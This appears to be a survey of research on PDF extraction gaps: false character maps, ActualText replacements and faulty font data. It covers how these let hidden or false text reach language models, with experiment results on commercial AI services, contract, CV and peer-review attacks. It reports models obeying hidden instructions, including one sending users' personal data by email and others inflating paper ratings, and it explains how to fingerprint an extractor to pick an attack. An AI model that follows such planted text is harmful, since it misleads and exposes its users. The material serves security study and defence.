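Eleven of the 25 extraction gaps can cause visible text to be extracted as different words. In three of them (EG01 to EG03), the file supplies false text for visible characters. In the other eight (EG18 to EG25), information about a font is missing or misleading, so extractors have to guess.

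### A false entry in the ToUnicode map

In EG01, code 82 in a font draws the letter R. The font's ToUnicode map would normally pair that code with R too, but Liu and Ming changed the entry to A. The renderer never uses the map, so the page still shows an R, but an extractor that follows the map returns an A. The code and its position, size and colour are unchanged.

The false entry applies wherever the font uses that code. If "Rim" becomes "Aim", then "Report" in the same font becomes "Aeport", and the misspelling may reveal the change. Changed digits are harder to notice. If a map turned every 3 into an 8, any date, price or page number containing a 3 would change but still look like an ordinary number. The error might be found only by checking the numbers against each other, for example by adding up an invoice.

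Most extractors follow the map. Seven of the ten tools that both render and extract returned the false text in EG01, as did all six text pipelines. Agreement between two extractors is therefore weak evidence that their text matches the page, because both may have followed the same false map.

Ignoring these maps is not a practical answer, because many composite fonts have no other record of their characters.

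### Replacement text for accessibility

ActualText applies to a marked piece of content rather than a whole font. For example, a book designer might draw the first letter of a chapter as a picture and use ActualText to supply the letter so that a screen reader can pronounce the whole word.

In Liu and Ming's illustration of EG02, the page shows "SAFE" and the replacement text is "FRAUD". The replacement affects only that occurrence and can be longer than the original. A replacement can also cover a whole passage. One of their test documents displays a news story about a library reopening after repairs, while an extractor that uses ActualText returns a different account. EG03 applies ActualText to individual characters. Some extractors handle replacements only for whole spans, so they may return a partly changed word, stray spaces or the original text.

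Only five of the 16 processing stacks returned the replacement text, and those five were using the attribute as the standard specifies. Software with better accessibility support is therefore more exposed to this attack.

Ollama and LM Studio, two popular programs for running language models on a personal computer, were not affected by either ActualText gap. Liu and Ming attribute this to the programs' PDF extractors, which ignore the ActualText attribute, and not to any resistance in the models. If a developer later added ActualText support, perhaps to recover decorative letters correctly, the program would become vulnerable even with the same model.

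Dropping ActualText would harm the people it was designed for, who are also exposed to the attack. A blind person whose screen reader uses ActualText hears the replacement, while a sighted colleague reads the visible words. If a language model also receives the replacement, its output will be consistent with what the blind person heard, so that person will have no reason to suspect the text.

### When font information is missing

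#### Type 3 fonts and the names of glyphs

In a Type 3 font, each glyph is a named drawing made with ordinary PDF commands. If the font has no ToUnicode map, an extractor may try to work out the character from the name. But a producer can attach the name for C to a drawing of an A.

The page in EG18 shows "ABC", but the names of its three glyphs stand for C, A and B. Liu and Ming ran this file through seven document loaders in LangChain and got four different results.

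| Extracted text | Loader's library | What the library appears to do |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | PDFium, pdfminer, Unstructured in fast mode | Treats the raw codes as Unicode numbers |
| CAB | PyMuPDF | Takes a letter from each glyph name |
| The three glyph names in full | pypdf, Docling in text mode | Outputs the names unchanged |
| Nothing | OpenDataLoader | Drops the text |

The crudest method extracted the right letters only because the raw codes happened to be the Unicode numbers for A, B and C. A more sophisticated extractor interpreted the names and got the letters wrong.

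Liu and Ming write that no integrity check based on differences would detect the change, because both versions contain the same letters. That is true of a check that counts letters, but one that compares them in order would find a mismatch at the first letter if it had a correct reading of the page to compare with.

EG24 uses the same kind of font with a four-character string, but nine of the ten render-and-extract tools and five of the six pipelines were exposed, compared with two in each group for EG18. This is possibly because the raw codes in EG24 no longer spelled the visible text, so the crude method could no longer produce the right text by luck. A tool that passes one test with a Type 3 font may therefore fail another.

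#### Composite fonts with missing entries

A composite font refers to a second font, called its descendant, which contains the glyphs. In six of the gaps, one entry is missing from this arrangement. The page looks the same without it, but the extracted text can change.

| Gap | Missing entry | Render-and-extract tools exposed, out of 10 | Text pipelines exposed, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EG19 | The composite font's subtype | 2 | 1 |
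| EG20 | The descendant's subtype | 5 | 1 |
| EG21 | The font descriptor, a general description of the font | 4 | 4 |
| EG22 | The character collection | 4 | 3 |
| EG23 | The entry that identifies the descendant as a font | 5 | 4 |
| EG25 | The default glyph width | 4 | 3 |

In EG23, some extractors read single-byte codes in pairs and turn English into Chinese characters. EG25 is the oddest of the six because removing a default width changed the extracted text in seven of the 16 processing stacks, even though that width doesn't affect which character a code represents.

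An attacker can make a false ToUnicode map return any text, but has less control over a composite font with a missing entry. The extractor's fallback then determines the output, which is often gibberish. The more likely harm is omission, where a reader sees a clause and the model receives nothing it can use. Some software also handles the fallback output badly. LM Studio timed out on three of the six files, those for EG21, EG22 and EG25.

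In the earlier attack studies they compared, Liu and Ming found no direct counterpart to the six composite-font gaps or the two gaps that use ActualText. Attacks that use false character maps and Type 3 fonts are older.

### From plagiarism checks to language models

Researchers had made a PDF's visible shapes differ from its stored characters years before chatbots could read documents. Markwood, Shen and colleagues (2017) observed in *PDF Mirage* that PDFs seem trustworthy because most people cannot edit them with common software. Their technique, which they called content masking, targeted three kinds of service that read documents automatically.

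Some academic conferences use software to match papers with suitable reviewers. An author could mask a paper's text to steer it towards a colluding reviewer. Markwood and colleagues reproduced this attack for INFOCOM, a computer networking conference. Their second attack defeated plagiarism detection, particularly by Turnitin. They aimed for specific low similarity scores rather than making all the copied text unrecognisable, because a small overlap with other work looks natural.

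The third attack put masked documents into search indexes. According to a patent based on the same research (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2020, *Content masking attacks against information-based services and defenses thereto*), a search engine could list such a document under harmless keywords while a person who opened it saw spam or illegal material.

#### Fonts that conceal instructions

Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models in *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* by altering the font table that links codes to shapes. The stored codes spelled out an instruction for the model, but the page displayed different characters. EG01 instead keeps the correct shapes and uses a false map, but in both cases the reader and the model get different text.

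In their first experiment, models read web pages and PDFs containing hidden instructions to repeat a corporate slogan or favour a political view. The attack succeeded more often in PDFs (70 per cent for slogans and 63 per cent for political views) than on web pages (47 and 20 per cent). Repeating the instruction raised the success rate from 10 per cent for a single copy to as much as 50 per cent. Instructions near the top of a document also succeeded more often than those near the bottom.

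Of the six models tested, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-4.1 was the most vulnerable, at 77 per cent for slogans and 80 per cent for political views. Xiong and colleagues suggest that better language skills may make a model easier to attack. Six models from two companies are not much evidence for a trend, and the companies may also have used different PDF software.

The second experiment used Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a tool that could send email from the user's Gmail account. The user had already authorised the tool and mentioned personal information earlier in the chat. The model then received a document with concealed instructions to send that information to the attacker. Each condition had 60 trials.

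| Information | Sent after a direct instruction | Sent after a disguised instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 67% | 100% |
| Name | 50% | 92% |
| Phone number | 43% | 90% |
| Location | 30% | 87% |
| Credit card number | 0% | 30% |
| Social Security number | 0% | 20% |

The size of the wording effect is uncertain. Xiong and colleagues call the design of the instruction decisive, and the table seems to support them, but in their regression analysis only the sensitivity of the information had a statistically significant effect.

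These experiments used altered fonts to hide an instruction from the human reader. The outcome then depended on whether the model obeyed it. The experiments did not compare altered fonts with other ways of hiding the same instruction, so the percentages reflect how a group of models from early 2025 responded to concealed commands more than how effective the font technique is.

#### Altered text on six platforms

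In *Exploiting PDF Obfuscation in LLMs, arXiv, and More* (February 2026), Luo, Zhang and Zhong tested a simpler outcome, whether a service would read the wrong words. They gave six platforms PDFs that looked the same as harmless ones but had altered links between character codes and glyphs. Most systems that relied on text extraction were vulnerable, while those that used OCR were robust. This fits the results for EG01, in which 13 of 16 processing stacks returned the false text.

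The same study examined how arXiv, a repository of research papers, detects whether an author produced a PDF with the typesetting system TeX. Luo and colleagues found that the check relied on metadata and fonts, and they bypassed it completely without changing how the page looked. Font data can therefore cause software to misidentify a document's origin as well as its words.

### Maryland on the page, Delaware in the text

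In Tritium's *Noroboto*, Miller (2026) applied the idea to contracts. Tritium, which makes document software for lawyers, worked with the legal technology group LegalQuants to embed deceptive fonts in Word and PDF files. Both formats allow embedded fonts so that a document has the same layout on every computer. Lawyers depend on this because page numbers can have legal meaning.

The team tried three versions of the attack in the spring of 2026.

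| Version | What the software reads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full obfuscation | Meaningless characters throughout | The strongest AI agents recovered the text by rendering the pages and running OCR |
| Partial obfuscation | Meaningless characters in place of one term | Some platforms, particularly inexpensive ones, answered a question about the term wrongly from the Word file |
| Replacement | "Delaware" where the page shows "Maryland" | Every platform tested gave the wrong governing law from the Word file, and most did from the PDF |

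The partly obfuscated document was a confidentiality agreement. The obfuscation hid that the agreement's obligations extended to "successors and assigns", meaning whoever later took over a party's business or rights. The team asked the platforms directly whether the agreement contained such a term.

Complete obfuscation was the easiest of these attacks for a capable agent to overcome, although it looks like the most aggressive. ChatGPT 5.5, working in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, solved an early version as if it were a simple cipher. It also found that the team had left the original glyph names in the font. After the team strengthened the font, the leading models still recovered the contract from images of its pages. Free models did worse, and some invented the contents. One suggested that the party disclosing information was "Google, Inc."

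When extraction produces a page of meaningless characters, an agent can easily tell that it has failed and has a reason to try something else. The error is harder to notice when the extracted text of a contract wrongly names Delaware as the governing law, because the sentence is grammatical, Delaware is a common choice in American contracts, and the rest of the document is intact. Tritium suspects that agents accept text that looks valid because rendering and OCR are resource-intensive, and that they are even more likely to do so with long documents.

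Tritium did not test this explanation separately. It also does not name most of the platforms or report the number of trials, so its results are weaker evidence about AI products in general than those of Liu and Ming. But the contrast between the versions is informative, because agents that could defeat the technique when it garbled a whole contract did not check for it when it changed one word.

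Some legal software would avoid this problem because it reads text from an image of the page. Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge and another* reports that the company's AI tool, CoCounsel, runs OCR on the Word and PDF files that users import.

The replacement leaves traces in the file. "Maryland" and "Delaware" both have eight letters, but the first *a* in "Maryland" has to become an *e* while the second stays an *a*, and one font with one map cannot do both. According to Tritium, a replacement may in the worst case need a new embedded font for every altered glyph. A short contract with several nearly identical fonts would deserve a closer look, although ordinary PDFs often contain several fonts too.

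The following week, van der Slikke-Kirillov's *Noroboto and the PDF that lied twice* described a version for PDFs that used a false ToUnicode map. The page shows a settlement of $1,400,000, but the extracted amount is $400. A lawyer would probably question a settlement that small, but a company's automated system may only compare the amount with a threshold to decide who has to approve the payment. The settlement could then go to a junior employee or need no senior approval.

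A changed figure is easier to notice when the document contains something to check it against. A model could find the contradiction if a contract also writes the amount in words, or if the items on an invoice add up to a different total. It can't check a date, account number or dosage this way if the value appears only once and nothing else in the document relates to it.

### Why filters for hidden text miss these changes

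A filter for hidden text checks whether a reader can see each piece of text. The text in EG01 to EG03 is visible, so a filter could perform all six visibility checks from the section on hidden text correctly and still pass the false words to the model. To find the mismatch, the filter would have to compare the shapes on the page with the characters in the extracted text.

OpenDataLoader advertises protection against prompt injection in PDFs, but such filters can be narrow. It removed near-invisible small print, text flattened to zero height and text on switched-off layers, yet Liu and Ming found that it still extracted the false text from EG01.

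A filter that looks for commands would catch some of the instructions in the font experiments of 2025, but not "Delaware" or "$400". Xiong and colleagues submitted their fonts to 60 antivirus programs, and none flagged them. Such programs mainly look for harmful code and signs of known malware, and a font with the wrong shapes contains neither.

An attacker can also do the reverse, giving the software harmless text while the person sees something dangerous. LayerX, a browser security company, built a web page with video game fan fiction as its underlying text. A custom font and styling made the browser display instructions that would have given an attacker control of the reader's computer. In December 2025, LayerX asked eleven AI assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whether the page was safe, and all of them missed the danger. A security filter that read only the extracted text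 of a PDF would have the same weakness.

A model may receive the wrong words from a PDF whose author did not mean to deceive it. *Obfuscated PDF*, a set of notes from Oxford, describes an experiment in remapping fonts to make documents that look and print normally but are difficult to copy text from. The purpose was to deter casual plagiarism, and the notes concede that a determined copier could retype the text or use OCR. Many academic papers also contain Type 3 fonts without a ToUnicode map because of the software that produced them.

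## Which AI services are exposed, and what decides it?

Developers usually send PDFs from their own software to a commercial model through an application programming interface (API). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all document that their APIs give the model a PDF's extracted text as well as images of its pages. False text in the file can therefore reach the model despite the images.

### What the companies document

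According to a November 2026 version of OpenAI's *File inputs*, the API extracts text and page images from a PDF and sends both to any model that can read images. Developers can choose how detailed the images are, but the API sends the text at every setting. The default is high detail for GPT-5.6 and later models and low detail for earlier ones.

Claude receives much the same input. According to Anthropic's *PDF support*, the system converts each page into an image, extracts the page's text and gives Claude both together.

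Google's *Document understanding* says that Gemini reads PDFs with "native vision" and that, for Gemini 3, Google also extracts the text embedded in the file and gives it to the model. Google doesn't charge for this text, so developers can't tell from their bills that the model receives it. A Portuguese version from September 2026, *Entendimento de documentos*, describes the same process.

Anthropic has different rules for the Claude app, which it explains in a help page, *Upload files to Claude*.

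| Route | What the model receives from a PDF | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Text and page images | 50 MB, with no page limit stated |
| Anthropic's API | Text and page images | 600 pages, or 100 for models with a 200,000-token context window |
| Claude app, up to 100 pages | Text and visual content | See the next row |
| Claude app, 101 to 1,000 pages | Text only | 1,000 pages |
| Google's Gemini API, with Gemini 3 | Text and page images | 50 MB or 1,000 pages |

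A context window is the amount of material a model can take in at once. When a 300-page contract is sent through Anthropic's API to a model with a large context window, the model gets both the text and an image of every page. If a user uploads the same contract to the Claude app, the model gets only the text and can't compare it with how the pages look.

The choice of cloud provider can have the same effect. Amazon sells access to Claude through its Bedrock service. Bedrock's Converse API sends Claude only the text extracted from a PDF unless the developer turns on citations, a feature that links answers to passages in the document. Anthropic estimates that a three-page PDF uses about 1,000 tokens as text only and about 7,000 when page images are included. A developer who leaves citations off may not realise that this also removes the page images.

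Other hosts also set their own rules. Google Cloud's *Document understanding* lists page limits for Gemini models that range from 6 to 3,000 pages per file. On Microsoft's support forum, Alabdullah (2025) reported that Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, had rejected a 20-page PDF sent to GPT-4.1 for containing too many images, although the developer had not deliberately sent any. A Microsoft representative replied that a 160-page text-only PDF had worked in testing.

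None of the three companies describes a step that compares the extracted text with the image. A model that receives both may detect a conflict, but it has to do so while carrying out the user's request.

### The test of seven services

In March 2026, Liu and Ming sent altered PDFs to seven commercial services through their APIs. They chose each company's most capable model that officially supported PDFs at the time. Three of the seven, Kimi K2.6, Qwen-Long and GLM-5.1, came from Chinese companies.

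They built 36 tasks, each using a one-page document, from the 25 extraction gaps in their catalogue. There were more tasks than gaps because some gaps suited two kinds of task. They sent each task to each service ten times, in separate calls, for a total of 2,520 calls. The requests were ordinary, such as to summarise an article.

To check that the altered text caused the wrong answers, the researchers removed the alteration from every file, kept the visible page and the request the same, and ran each file five times on each service. None of these 1,260 control runs produced the attacker's claim or answer. If the runs were independent, zero cases would be unlikely if the models gave the attacker's answer by chance more than about 0.24 per cent of the time, so lucky guesses cannot explain the successful attacks.

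Every service was exposed to at least 12 of the 25 gaps. Liu and Ming also ran the tasks by hand in each company's web chat.

| Model | Gaps exposed through the API | Gaps exposed in web chat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 14 |
| Qwen-Long (API), Qwen 3.5 (web) | 17 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 |

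These totals rank danger poorly because they give every gap the same weight, although some let an attacker insert a whole false paragraph and others only garble a word. An attacker also needs just one method that works. Gemini had the lowest API total, but it was exposed to 10 of the 11 hidden-text gaps, while GPT-5.4 was exposed to all 11. Someone planting an invisible paragraph would therefore have had nearly as many methods to choose from with Gemini as with GPT-5.4.

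### One success in ten

A gap counted as exposed if the attack worked in at least one of the ten calls for any of its tasks. The rule is lenient towards attackers. An attack that works only 5 per cent of the time has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten calls, and if it does, it counts the same as one that works every time.

The rule is still reasonable for deciding whether altered text can get through at all. The control runs never produced the attacker's answer, so even one success is good evidence that the text reached the model. But a count based on this rule could exaggerate the practical risk if most of the successes were rare.

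When the attack worked at all, it usually worked at least eight times out of ten. Liu and Ming recorded successes for 69 combinations of a service and a summary task, and 65 of these met that threshold. For question answering, 96 of 100 did. Requiring at least eight successes out of ten would therefore exclude only eight combinations. Even if each of those were the only evidence for a different gap, the total across the seven services would fall only from 113 exposed gaps to 105.

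Ten calls are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Liu and Ming calculate that eight successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from 49 to 94 per cent, and ten out of ten with a rate from 72 to 100 per cent. The results show that most attacks either worked repeatedly or never worked, but a company could not use them to predict how many of its next thousand invoices would go wrong.

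One would expect this pattern if exposure depends mainly on software that runs before the model. An extractor normally handles the same file the same way every time, while a model's answers can vary between calls.

### Summaries and short answers

For the summary tasks, the page showed a short news article, but the extracted text contained a false passage that was either added to the article or replaced it. Liu and Ming asked for a summary of two or three sentences suitable for a daily news brief. They searched the answers for terms that appeared only in the false passage, then checked every apparent success by hand. They did not count summaries that only warned the user about hidden text.

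The question-answering tasks altered something much smaller. Some joined a hidden suffix to a visible review code, as in the LangChain test. The model was asked to answer from the document, returning only the exact words of the answer, and the attack succeeded if the model returned the altered code.

| Gap family | Summary tasks | Question-answering tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement text and false character maps (3 gaps) | 2 | 3 |
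| Hidden text (11 gaps) | 11 | 9 |
| Reading order (3 gaps) | 0 | 3 |
| Font decoding (8 gaps) | 0 | 8 |

Summaries suit tests of hidden text and replacement text, which can carry whole sentences, because they show whether a false passage can enter the document. A changed reading order or a missing font entry cannot easily produce a fluent new paragraph, but it can attach a value to the wrong label or corrupt a code. A summary might leave out that detail, in which case only a direct question would expose the error.

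Attacks succeeded at least once in 76 per cent of the combinations of service and summary task, compared with 62 per cent for question answering. The question-answering tasks included all the reading-order and font gaps, which many extractors handle correctly, so the difference does not mean that summarising is riskier.

Kimi K2.6 is the clearest example of a service that would have looked safer if tested only with hidden paragraphs. Its file extraction suppressed most of them, so its summaries seldom repeated them. But when Liu and Ming put a few hidden characters beside a visible code, Kimi returned the altered code for most of the same hiding methods. Its filtering seems to have worked on separate blocks of text and missed hidden characters within a visible line.

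The question-answering format may understate how often the models would report a mismatch between the text and the page image in ordinary use, because a model instructed to return only the answer has no room to mention one. Howard's assistants had room on their answer sheets to flag the hidden problem, and both did. But many automated systems also ask for only a value, such as an invoice total, and leave no room for a warning.

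### Does the ingestion stack matter more than the model?

Liu and Ming conclude that exposure depends mainly on the ingestion stack. The best test would change the stack and the model separately, holding the other fixed each time. Outsiders cannot fully control either in a commercial service, but several of the comparisons come close to this test.

#### The same model through different routes

GPT-5.4 was exposed to 21 gaps through OpenAI's API and 17 through Azure. The four absent through Azure were text outside the page, text with a font size close to zero, text flattened to zero height, and the two-column reading-order test. The false character map and most of the font gaps still worked through Azure. Azure therefore appears to have removed or corrected some text with unusual geometry before the model received it.

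Changing the host can alter the result, but it doesn't always. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, was exposed to 15 gaps both directly and through Amazon Bedrock. The Bedrock result doesn't necessarily apply to all of Bedrock's interfaces, since the Converse API alone can send either text with images or text only.

Claude was exposed to four more gaps in web chat than through the API, and GPT-5.4 to two fewer. Grok's difference of one gap is too small to support much of a conclusion, and the Qwen comparison involves two different models.

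Gemini changed the most, from 12 gaps through the API to none in web chat. Google documents that the Gemini 3 API supplies extracted text, whereas the web product behaved as if it read only page images, except when Liu and Ming tried a 120-page file. Users can therefore tell little about a model's exposure from its name unless they also know which product they are using. The breakdown of Gemini's API failures is less certain than the total, because Liu and Ming report in one place that no font-decoding attack succeeded but elsewhere list font decoding among the affected families.

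#### Different models from the same company

Three Anthropic models of very different capability, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, were exposed to the same 15 gaps. If more capable models were much better at rejecting altered text, Opus should have avoided some of the attacks that misled Haiku. Liu and Ming attribute the identical exposure to a shared ingestion service.

That explanation is likely, but the researchers could not observe the service directly. Their evidence that the models shared it included the identical results. Those results could also arise if models from one company have similar training and respond similarly to conflicting text and images. For these files, the comparison does rule out that general capability affected which attacks worked.

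Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 were both exposed to 21 gaps and GPT-5.5 to 18. The three missing from GPT-5.5 were off-page, near-zero and zero-height text, which are also three of the four that disappeared on Azure. A filter that checks the size and position of text would explain this pattern better than a model that had become better at noticing hidden text. It is hard to see why such a model would ignore zero-height text but still accept white or transparent text.

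#### Applications on a user's own computer

Ollama and LM Studio extract text from PDFs on the user's own machine. Altered text reached the model's input for 16 gaps in Ollama and 17 in LM Studio, about as many as in the commercial APIs. Running a model locally can keep a document private, but it doesn't protect against misleading extraction.

For these applications, Liu and Ming instead inspected the input prepared for the model and counted a gap as exposed if the altered text was there. The local totals therefore don't measure how the models would respond to that text, and they aren't directly comparable with the other totals.

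They do avoid an ambiguity in the tests of commercial services. When a service answers correctly in all ten calls, its extractor may have removed the false text, or the model may have received that text but answered from the page image instead. Only inspecting the model's input can show which happened.

#### Where the model still makes a difference

Some evidence from Office files suggests that the model itself affects whether an attack succeeds. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* tested Notion, a document application that lets users choose among several models. The attacks misled most of those models, but not all. If Notion prepares files the same way for every model, the differences must come from the models.

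The ingestion stack determines whether the model receives the false text and whether it also receives an image of the page. The evidence from PDFs suggests that the stack explains most of the variation among the services tested, but none of the experiments compared several models' answers to identical input.

### Identifying an extractor that users cannot see

AI companies rarely name the software that extracts text from uploaded files. But someone can learn a lot about it by uploading a harmless document that extractors are known to read differently, then asking the service to repeat the text.

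The method works by elimination. If a service returns the altered order for all three of Liu and Ming's reading-order tests, its output matches only four of the 16 processing stacks they examined: MuPDF, PDFBox, PDF.js and pypdf. A page with a misleading Type 3 font can then narrow the list. If the service returns the full names of the glyphs, the result matches pypdf, and if it returns "CAB" where the page shows "ABC", it matches MuPDF.

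Qwen-Long was exposed to all three reading-order gaps. Liu and Ming infer that its file extraction keeps the order of the content stream. It may do this without using any of those four programs, because another extractor could keep the same order.

Liu and Ming told all 16 stacks apart with a four-page file that combines the false character map, the three-column grid and two missing font entries. Four tests with two possible results each would give 16 combinations, just enough to separate 16 stacks if each stack gave a different one. These pages allow more combinations because an extractor can also return unrelated characters or nothing at all.

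The tests should be as independent as possible. Two tests for hidden text may divide the extractors into nearly the same groups, so the second adds little. Reading order and font decoding depend on different parts of the software, so two extractors that give the same result on one will often differ on the other.

The extractor behind a commercial service is harder to identify, because the service may also clean up the text, divide it into chunks or use OCR when extraction fails, and any of these steps can change the result. Product names can also mislead, as Adobe's desktop Acrobat and its online PDF extraction service were each exposed to gaps that the other was not. In one web chat test, Kimi displayed a record of using the PyPDF2 library, but its final answer did not match what that record implied.

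Attackers can use such a test file to choose a method that will work on a particular service. The file contains no malicious instructions, so a filter that looks for commands would find nothing to reject.

A customer can use the same file to check a service without the vendor's cooperation. Before relying on its contract software, a law firm could test whether the software reads hidden text, then repeat the test after each update. Repeating the test would have detected the change between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 if the file had included one of the three gaps that closed. Auditors mainly need to know whether the text that reaches the model matches the page, so they don't need to identify the exact library.

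### Newer models and the companies' responses

The services have changed since the March 2026 results. The newest OpenAI model in Liu and Ming's comparison was GPT-5.5, but OpenAI's documentation now uses GPT-6.2 Astra in its examples. Newer OpenAI models also receive more detailed page images by default, which may help them detect conflicts between the page and the extracted text. However, the API still sends the extracted text.

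More recent tests are either very small or are about Office files. Howard's November 2026 quiz shows only that hidden PDF text could still reach Claude and Codex.

Liu, Liu and colleagues tested Word, Excel and PowerPoint files on a larger scale in *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (August 2026). They found 21 ways a file could show one fact in Microsoft Office and give another to an extractor. In one, an attacker sets the saved result of a spreadsheet formula to 92,874. Excel recalculates the formula and shows 57,299, but an extractor that cannot calculate formulas returns 92,874.

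The team made ten documents for each of the 21 methods, using excerpts from financial reports, and sent each document ten times to each of four APIs, for 8,400 trials in total. The APIs returned the planted fact in 48 to 76 per cent of their trials. Twenty of the 21 methods worked on at least one service, counting these APIs and seven web chatbots.

In the study, exposure varied between products even where the provider said they used the same model, which supports the explanation based on the ingestion stack. Liu and colleagues could also match a service's pattern of errors to possible extractor configurations, although several configurations could fit the same pattern. In the 16 popular open-source AI projects they examined, the default settings for Office files relied heavily on the same few affected extractor families. A developer who builds on these projects may therefore use an affected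 extractor without having chosen it.

*When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* found much the same when it tested four chat assistants and four coding agents in use in October 2026. Every product failed on at least one of the five attacks. The most effective attack used a number format, common for showing figures in thousands, that makes Excel display a stored value of 1,000,000 as $1,000. All four chat assistants and three of the four coding agents gave the wrong figure at least nine times out of ten.

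These rates are not estimates for PDFs. OpenAI's API sends only the text of Word and PowerPoint files and processes spreadsheets separately, Google treats formats other than PDF as plain text, and the Claude app extracts only their text. A model that receives an Office file this way doesn't get the page image it would usually get with a PDF, so it is less likely to find the discrepancy.

Liu and Ming reported their PDF findings to all seven companies before submitting the paper. They describe the discussions as ongoing and do not treat the companies' replies as confirmation that the problem affects them. They also do not link the three gaps that closed in GPT-5.5 to their report. Customers would have to retest a service to find out whether it has since closed any of the other gaps.

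## What do models do with injected text, and what has happened in practice?

A model that receives text its user cannot see may ignore the text, follow an instruction in it, repeat a false claim from it, or warn the user about it. It may also warn the user and still repeat the claim.

A PDF report on tokenised deposits, which are bank deposits recorded as digital tokens, shows how hard these outcomes can be to tell apart. It came from RWA.io, a company in that market. Transparent text on its cover and ninth page described RWA.io as the leading platform and contained instructions for AI systems to recommend it. In *I Found a Prompt Injection Attack*, Turrin describes uploading the file to four chatbots and asking for the recommended solution or leading source in the field. SuperGrok and ChatGPT named RWA.io. Claude did too, but warned that the file contained hidden instructions to promote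 the company. Gemini named Canton Networks.

Turrin concludes that the hidden text fooled two of the four chatbots, but the answers have other possible explanations. A chatbot that named RWA.io may have obeyed the command in the hidden text, believed the claim in it, or named the company because it published the report. Turrin asked only one question, worded to match the hidden text, and did not test a copy of the file without that text. Claude's answer is the most informative because it shows that a model can detect an injection and still give the answer that the injection promotes.

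### Why ignoring commands is not enough

False statements can still mislead a model that refuses to follow instructions in documents. Wermelinger gives the example of CVs with hidden text that embellishes the candidate's experience. The employer has asked the model to judge the candidate by the CV, so the model has to treat the CV's statements as evidence.

Job applicants already hide commands and false qualifications in their CVs. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) calls these instruction injection and data injection, and gives six real examples. Two contained instructions, and the other four contained a long list of skills, a description of experience as a senior data engineer, a copy of job requirements and qualifications, and a certification.

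Data injection seems to be much more common than direct commands. According to Lrytas' *Nematomas sakinys PDF faile gali apgauti DI* (2026), researchers examined 196,682 real, anonymised CVs and found hidden injections in 2,030, or about 1 per cent. More than 90 per cent of the injections were not direct commands to change the candidate's evaluation, although the share of explicit instructions was growing in newer CVs. A filter that looks only for commands would therefore miss most of these injections.

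*ResumeShield* (2026) cites a finding that false qualifications can also be more reliable than commands, because many screening systems sort a CV into fields, such as skills and experience, before scoring it. An invented skill fits into one of these fields, but a command may not fit any and so may never reach the scoring stage.

*ResumeShield* also describes experiments in which hidden self-promotion raised a candidate's ranking when the candidates were of similar quality and few of them used it. The advantage collapsed when many did. The count of real CVs measures how often applicants try to influence the software, but not how many got an interview as a result.

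### What happens when a model reviews a paper?

Some of the most detailed experiments on hidden instructions come from scientific peer review. Reviewers may upload a submission to a chatbot even if the conference forbids it, and the paper's author controls the PDF.

In *Publish to Perish* (2025), Collu, Salviati and colleagues imitated a busy reviewer who relies on a chatbot's answer. They collected four different prompts by asking researchers how they would request a review from a chatbot. They then added tiny white text to the PDFs of 26 papers rejected by ICLR, a machine learning conference.

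Two kinds of hidden text were meant to raise the rating. One was written as if the user wanted to accept the paper and give it the highest scores. The other was an instruction to act as a reviewer who wanted to accept it. For GPT-4o, the researchers ran each paper ten times with each reviewing prompt, which gave 1,040 reviews for each version of the papers. They tested the other models on only two papers.

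| Model | Papers | Mean rating without hidden text | With the false preference | With the reviewer role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 7.93 | 9.79 | 9.01 |
| o3 | 2 | 6.40 | 9.39 | 8.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 7.23 | 7.78 | 8.19 |

GPT-4o rated the rejected papers almost eight out of ten on average even without hidden text, so the attack could raise that average by only about two points. The false preference raised it by nearly that much, and about 80 per cent of the resulting reviews had a rating of ten. Ratings from o3 rose more, partly because they were lower without hidden text. Gemini's ratings rose by less than a point.

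The experiment shows that GPT-4o's assessment of a paper could depend on text that the reviewer never saw. It does not show how many conference decisions an attacker could reverse, because a rating of eight may already amount to a recommendation to accept, and a conference also considers other reviews.

#### Text that seems to come from the user

Chat software uses special markers to separate the user's messages from other material. Collu and colleagues put imitations of these markers before their hidden text, and much of the text's effect depended on them. In one test, the hidden text asked the model to replace some letters in its review with Cyrillic lookalikes. With a marker, GPT-4o complied in 90 per cent of reviews of one paper and 95 per cent of reviews of another. Without it, those rates fell to 0 and 5 per cent.

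A different hidden text depended much less on the marker. It made a false statement that the user was considering suicide and contained no command. The researchers wanted the model to abandon the review and offer help, and GPT-4o did so in all 1,040 attempts. When they removed the marker in a test on two papers, GPT-4o still did so in 93 per cent of attempts for one and 80 per cent for the other. A version written for Claude Sonnet 4 worked in all 40 attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash abandoned the review in 35 per cent of attempts.

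A model that responds to an apparent emergency is doing what its developers intended, but it has wrongly attributed the statement to the user. Training a model to refuse commands in documents might not prevent this, because the text contains no command. Most other false statements would probably have a weaker effect, since developers train models to give suicide risk special attention.

#### Did the instructions in real preprints work?

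Collu and colleagues also tested five instructions that other researchers had found in preprints, which are papers posted online, often before peer review. On two papers reviewed by GPT-4o, these instructions had no measurable effect on the ratings. In an earlier trial of one of them, the reviews still listed weaknesses, although the instruction asked for none. When the researchers asked GPT-4o whether the paper contained an instruction, it answered yes. This suggests that the model read the instruction and did not follow it, although the answer to a leading question is weak evidence.

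The researchers suspect that the real instructions failed because they contradicted the reviewer's request and had no markers. Other studies had more success with simple attacks. In *ChatGPT*, a paper on attacking and protecting AI reviewers, Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) summarise an experiment by Keuper on 1,000 ICLR papers. Keuper converted the PDFs to Markdown, a simple text format, and found that white text could raise ratings strongly, sometimes to perfect acceptance scores. The opposite results may reflect different models, wording or ways of preparing the files, so an instruction that fails in one test may still work on reviewers using other systems.

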